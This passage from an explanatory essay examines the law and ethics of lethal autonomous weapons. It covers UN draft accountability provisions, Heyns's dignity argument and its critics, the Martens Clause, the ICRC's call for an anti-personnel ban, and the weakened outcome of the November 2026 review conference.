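The group (GGE on LAWS) repeats the principle in its *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December 2025. Under the draft, states "must ensure individual accountability", including by operating the weapons within a responsible human chain of command. The draft recommends interfaces that people can understand, written guidance, and training in what the weapon can and cannot do. States would also have to suppress violations and keep effective internal mechanisms for investigating incidents.

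In Stop Killer Robots' *Box V* (2026), Jennifer Menninger told delegates in March that accountability was possible only if people had meaningful control over the weapons. Otherwise a chain of command could simply supply someone to blame. Several governments had seen a similar danger, according to Guterres's summary in the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024). They did not want "nominal human input", meaning input with no material effect on how the weapon selects or attacks targets, to count as human involvement. An officer who approves forty targets a minute is in the chain of command, but it would be unfair to treat that officer as having made all forty decisions.

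The September debate was about how much the provisions should require. In the United Nations transcript, Mozambique's delegate says that greater autonomy "should not create a gap in responsibility or accountability". Ukraine argued that the duties to suppress and investigate violations were already customary law and not purely a state's internal affair. A lawyer for the group IHLYI wanted states to also consider the individual responsibility of private-sector designers, programmers and testers.

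According to the United Nations record of 3 September, the chair, in den Bosch, presented a draft in which one paragraph, apparently the one on investigations, contained only "the essence that is needed" and did not interfere in internal matters. Armenia welcomed the fact that the text still included the human chain of command. The adopted report does contain measures on responsibility and accountability, as the chair told the United Nations meeting that prepared the November conference. But before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that it understood every "must" in the text to reflect obligations that states already had, according to the United Nations transcript.

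Under the 2019 principle, an officer cannot escape a charge by saying that the drone made the decision. But responsibility that cannot pass to a machine may still fall on no one, and in the ambulance case no one bears criminal responsibility. The draft's measures would make that outcome rarer, because an officer who ignored the guidance or skipped the training would have broken a duty that a court or a superior could enforce. The operator and commander in the ambulance case followed the guidance, so a government required to "ensure individual accountability" there could do so only by punishing someone who had done nothing wrong.

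Compensation is the part of the gap that a treaty could close. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a state that launches a satellite must generally pay for damage the satellite does on the ground, even if no one was at fault. A similar rule for autonomous weapons would entitle the families of the ambulance crew and patients to payment once investigators established whose drone it was, and would give the army a financial reason to buy better drones. Governments would resist, because wrongful strikes in a war are far more common than falling satellites and each side would dispute the other's evidence. The accountability provisions of the December 2025 draft do not mention compensation.

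## Why call these weapons "politically unacceptable and morally repugnant"?

The phrase is António Guterres's. On 25 September 2018 he told the General Assembly that the prospect of machines with "the discretion and power to take human life" was morally repugnant. On 5 November, at the Web Summit, a technology conference in Lisbon, he also called such machines "politically unacceptable" and said that international law should ban them. He repeated both descriptions at an informal UN meeting in New York in May 2025, according to UN News' *‘Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant’*. In the parts of a November 2026 video message quoted in Global Issues' *Guterres calls for a legally binding instrument for ‘killer robots'* (2026), he spoke of "merciless weapons" instead.

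Nakamitsu did not repeat the phrase in the December 2018 interview or in her August 2026 message to the expert group. The closest she has come in her own words is the "moral line" of the Envoy Magazine interview, which was about nuclear weapons. The phrase should therefore be credited to Guterres, although Nakamitsu had already pointed to a reason for calling the weapons morally repugnant.

### What a machine cannot grasp

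In 2017 Nakamitsu appealed to human dignity and the sanctity of human life without setting out an argument. Christof Heyns, a South African human rights lawyer, supplied one. As the UN's expert on unlawful executions, he had urged governments in 2013 to suspend work on autonomous weapons.

In *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, Heyns separates two questions, "can they do it?" and "should they do it?" The first is whether machines can hit the right targets. For the second, he assumes that they can. The person killed is then an enemy soldier whom the other side may lawfully kill, so any remaining complaint must be about how the soldier dies.

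The argument starts from the right to life, which protects people from being killed arbitrarily. Heyns follows the philosopher Peter Asaro in holding that a killing is arbitrary unless a person has thought about whether it is necessary. People have no authority to kill without thinking, so they can't give that authority to a machine. Heyns requires somebody to decide that force is needed in the particular case, though not before every shot. Neither the programmer of a fully autonomous weapon nor the person who switches it on can make that decision, because both are deciding in advance about people and situations they can only imagine. Heyns compares this to a mandatory death penalty, where a legislature decides that everyone who meets certain criteria must die and the judge cannot consider the individual defendant.

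The machine cannot supply the missing judgement either. It does not understand what a life is worth or what it means to end one, and more accurate sensors would not change that. Treating people with dignity means, among other things, not treating them as objects, and Heyns thinks a person whom such a weapon attacks has become "an object that has to be destroyed". That person also has nobody to ask for mercy. Appeals for mercy usually fail in war, but not always. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler came upon a crippled American bomber and escorted it to safety instead of shooting it down. Firing would have been legal, so a machine set to use all the force the law allows would have fired.

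Heyns adds that the weapons damage the dignity of the people on whose behalf they are used, who lose the chance to make a moral choice about the killing.

None of this applies to a weapon under what Heyns calls meaningful human control, a standard he sets lower than one might expect. He imagines a senior enemy commander in a building full of civilians. An air strike would flatten the building, while an autonomous weapon could go in and kill only the commander. Heyns thinks this could be acceptable because a person chose the target, the space is confined and the weapon strikes soon after launch.

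### Is dignity too vague?

Amanda Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, wants autonomous weapons banned but thinks dignity is a poor basis for the ban. In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2019), she points out that some writers use "dignity" to mean a worth that nobody can lose, and others a standing that humiliation can take away. The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher ties it to a short list of individual rights, such as the right not to be severely humiliated. By his definition, the most likely victims are civilians living in dread of an attack, rather than the soldiers Heyns has in mind, and remotely piloted drones can cause the same dread. Sharkey also cites KAIST, a South Korean university that faced a boycott over its weapons research. Its president promised to do no research "counter to human dignity", but it is hard to say what that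 promise rules out.

A vague concept can still have clear cases. Hardly anyone needs a definition of dignity to see that slavery violates it, and the laws of war already rely on terms as vague as "excessive". But this reply helps Heyns only if being killed by an algorithm is a clear violation of dignity, which the critics deny.

Sharkey would rather rely on the machines' inability to tell civilians from combatants or to understand what people are doing, but better software weakens that argument. Although Sharkey saw no good reason to expect that engineers could ever give machines moral understanding, a weapon might learn to recognize a surrender without it. Heyns meant his argument to hold even if weapons improved in this way.

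### Bullets and soldiers show no respect either

Patrick Lin, an American philosopher, raised a different objection at governments' 2015 expert meeting in Geneva, in testimony that became Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* Lin suspects that asking a robot to respect its victim is a category mistake, because a robot is a tool, like a bullet or a guided missile, and nobody asks those to be considerate. Soldiers don't usually reflect on the hopes and fears of the people they shoot either, and some act out of hatred. Lin warns that without a better account of what is wrong with these weapons, the case against them amounts to a "yuck" factor, the same disgust people once felt at blood transfusions and organ transplants.

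The comparison with a bullet is the weaker half of this argument. When a bullet is fired, someone capable of respect, whether or not they showed any, has chosen the target. An autonomous weapon takes over part of that person's job, so it is reasonable to ask what is lost when no person does it. Lin accepts part of the answer, which is that a soldier might at least act for the right reasons and a robot never can.

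Artillery is a harder case for Heyns. A gunner who shells a trench does not know who is in it, and Heyns accepts that the law lets commanders attack people by category. A soldier killed by the shell gets no more individual consideration than one killed by a drone. Heyns can reply that an officer decided this trench needed shelling this morning, but an officer can make the same decision about a drone sent there for ten minutes, and Heyns would probably say that drone was under meaningful control. His argument fully applies only to a weapon sent out for hours or days to find whoever fits a profile, because then nobody has judged that killing those people, there and then, is necessary. Many weapons that meet the usual definition of an autonomous weapon are not used this way.

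### Would a ban cost lives?

If Ronald Arkin is right that machines may one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers, rejecting autonomous weapons to protect human dignity could lead to more civilian deaths. Suppose an army's soldiers would kill 100 enemy fighters and 20 civilians while taking a town, and autonomous weapons would kill the same 100 fighters but only 12 civilians. If the army refuses to use the weapons, eight more civilians die. The fighters die either way, and their only gain from the refusal is that a person made the decision.

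Heyns replies that human rights do not always require the safest option, since torture and some kinds of mass surveillance stay forbidden even where they would save lives. He also cites a 2006 ruling in which Germany's Constitutional Court struck down a law that let the defence minister order a hijacked airliner shot down, partly because the law violated the dignity of the people on board.

These examples show that dignity can outweigh safety, but not that it does here. The ban on torture spares the prisoner from torture, and the German ruling spared innocent passengers from being killed by their own government. Under a ban on autonomous weapons, the fighters in the town would still die, but in a different way, and civilians would be harmed as a result. Lin also discusses the airliner ruling and grants that the parallel is not obvious, since critics of the weapons are not objecting to the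 sacrifice of innocent people.

Heyns has a better reply in the case of Stigler. If the soldiers in the example spared ten of the fighters out of mercy, the soldiers would kill 110 people and the machines 112. But nobody has measured how often soldiers show such mercy, and Heyns admits that they also commit atrocities out of fear and revenge, which machines would not. He also worries that people who no longer do the killing will have less reason to prevent wars. That may matter more than what happens in one town, but it is a prediction about politics, and it would apply to remotely piloted drones too.

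On these arguments, "morally repugnant" is a defensible judgement about a machine that finds and attacks people who match a profile, with nobody judging whether killing them is necessary. The judgement is much harder to defend if it covers every weapon that selects its own targets, or if a ban would clearly lead to more civilian deaths than it prevented.

### From revulsion to law

The Martens Clause, a provision in the laws of war, might give moral revulsion legal weight. It is named after Fyodor Martens, a Russian delegate to the Hague peace conference of 1899, and now appears in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. It says that where no treaty covers a case, civilians and combatants remain protected by customary law, the principles of humanity and the dictates of the public conscience. Neil Davison, in the UNODA collection, says the clause prevents the assumption that anything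 the law does not explicitly prohibit is permitted. He reports "a sense of deep discomfort" with weapons that put the use of force beyond human control.

Lawyers disagree about the clause's legal force. On the strongest reading, a weapon that offends the public conscience is already illegal, even if no treaty mentions it. The International Court of Justice did not go that far in its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons. It praised the clause as a way of keeping up with military technology, but did not find those weapons illegal in every circumstance. An appeal to the public conscience is therefore unlikely to settle the matter for drones. On a more modest reading, the clause helps lawyers interpret existing rules and gives governments a reason to write new ones. Governments wrote one in 1995, when they banned blinding laser weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons before armies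 had put them into general use.

It is also hard to find out what the public conscience dictates. In an Ipsos survey of 28 countries published in 2021, 61% of respondents opposed the use of autonomous weapons. But the political scientist Michael Horowitz found in 2016 that Americans became significantly more willing to develop them when told that other countries or armed groups might do so. Lin thinks surveys are useful evidence but no substitute for an argument, because majorities have supported racist policies.

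### The Red Cross line at people

Since 2021, the ICRC has recommended a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which would address the moral worry without outlawing missile defences. The ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on its law blog on 3 December, argues for returning to a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, asked in November for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people "either by design or in practice", according to Global Issues.

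Part of the case is Heyns's argument that nobody should die because software matched them to a profile. The other part is practical and follows from the rule of distinction. A fighter can surrender or collapse from a wound in a second, and a farmer with a rifle may never have been a fighter. A ban on using these weapons against people would remove the cases in which a machine is most likely to make a fatal mistake about someone's status.

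The practical half of the case seems stronger to me. If being killed by a machine's decision violates a soldier's dignity, it is odd to accept it when the soldier is inside a tank, since a tank crew can no more appeal for mercy than a soldier on foot can. Drawing the line at targeting people makes good sense as a rule for reducing mistakes. Inspectors and courts could also apply that rule, unlike a test of "dignity".

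Anti-personnel mines are a precedent, since they also kill whoever sets them off. Heyns notes that one can imagine a lawful use for such a mine, perhaps where no civilian ever goes, but that a ban is still right because the risk of abuse is so high. Most governments have accepted that reasoning for mines, though several of the best-armed have not.

### Is it politically unacceptable?

Whether something is repugnant does not depend on a vote, but whether governments accept it can be checked against what they do.

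The strongest numerical evidence for Guterres's view is the General Assembly's vote on Resolution 78/241 in December 2023, which passed by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Russia and India voted against it, and China and Israel abstained. The resolution affirmed that international law applies to autonomous weapons, cited an urgent need to address the concerns they raise, and asked Guterres to collect governments' views in a report. It did not ban anything, open treaty negotiations, or commit anyone to finishing a treaty by 2026. The United States could therefore consistently vote for it and continue to oppose binding rules. The vote shows that governments are worried about these weapons, but it does not show that they refuse to accept them.

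The convention's Seventh Review Conference, held in Geneva from 16 to 21 November, was the last realistic chance to make progress before Guterres's 2026 deadline. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Around 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, according to Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026).

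Drawing on reports by Politico and NPR, Stanciuc (2026) recounts in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and blocked formal negotiations all week. Russia also kept out observers, including the European Union, so delegates continued in informal meetings. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel resisted binding rules too. France wanted a document with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" but did not specify a binding protocol.

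ABC News reports that Russia and the United States are resisting because they want more freedom to develop the weapons. That motive is compatible with their public position that existing law is enough, because a government that trusts its own lawyers to review its drones has little to gain from letting other governments set the legal standard. The Pentagon had set up an Autonomous Warfare Command only the month before.

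Magnus Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text became weaker over a week of talks. He writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but his account of the wording is specific. The week began with a proposal to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028. By Friday afternoon this had become a "framework protocol", which few delegates seemed able to explain. At about two on Saturday morning the text was "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", which left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

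Governments adopted that version. A group of experts will work on an instrument under humanitarian law and report in 2028, but the decision leaves open whether the result will be binding. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that countries that wanted more gave way in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing. The ICRC (2026) regretted that there was no "clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a binding instrument.

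"Politically unacceptable" did not accurately describe governments' views in November 2026. Most governments wanted binding rules, but even supporters of a treaty mostly favoured banning some autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. Several of the countries best able to build the weapons would not agree to negotiate about them. Guterres's words make more sense as a demand, and he leaves office at the end of the year with that demand unmet. Nakamitsu, who has to work with all 128 parties, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half full or half empty.
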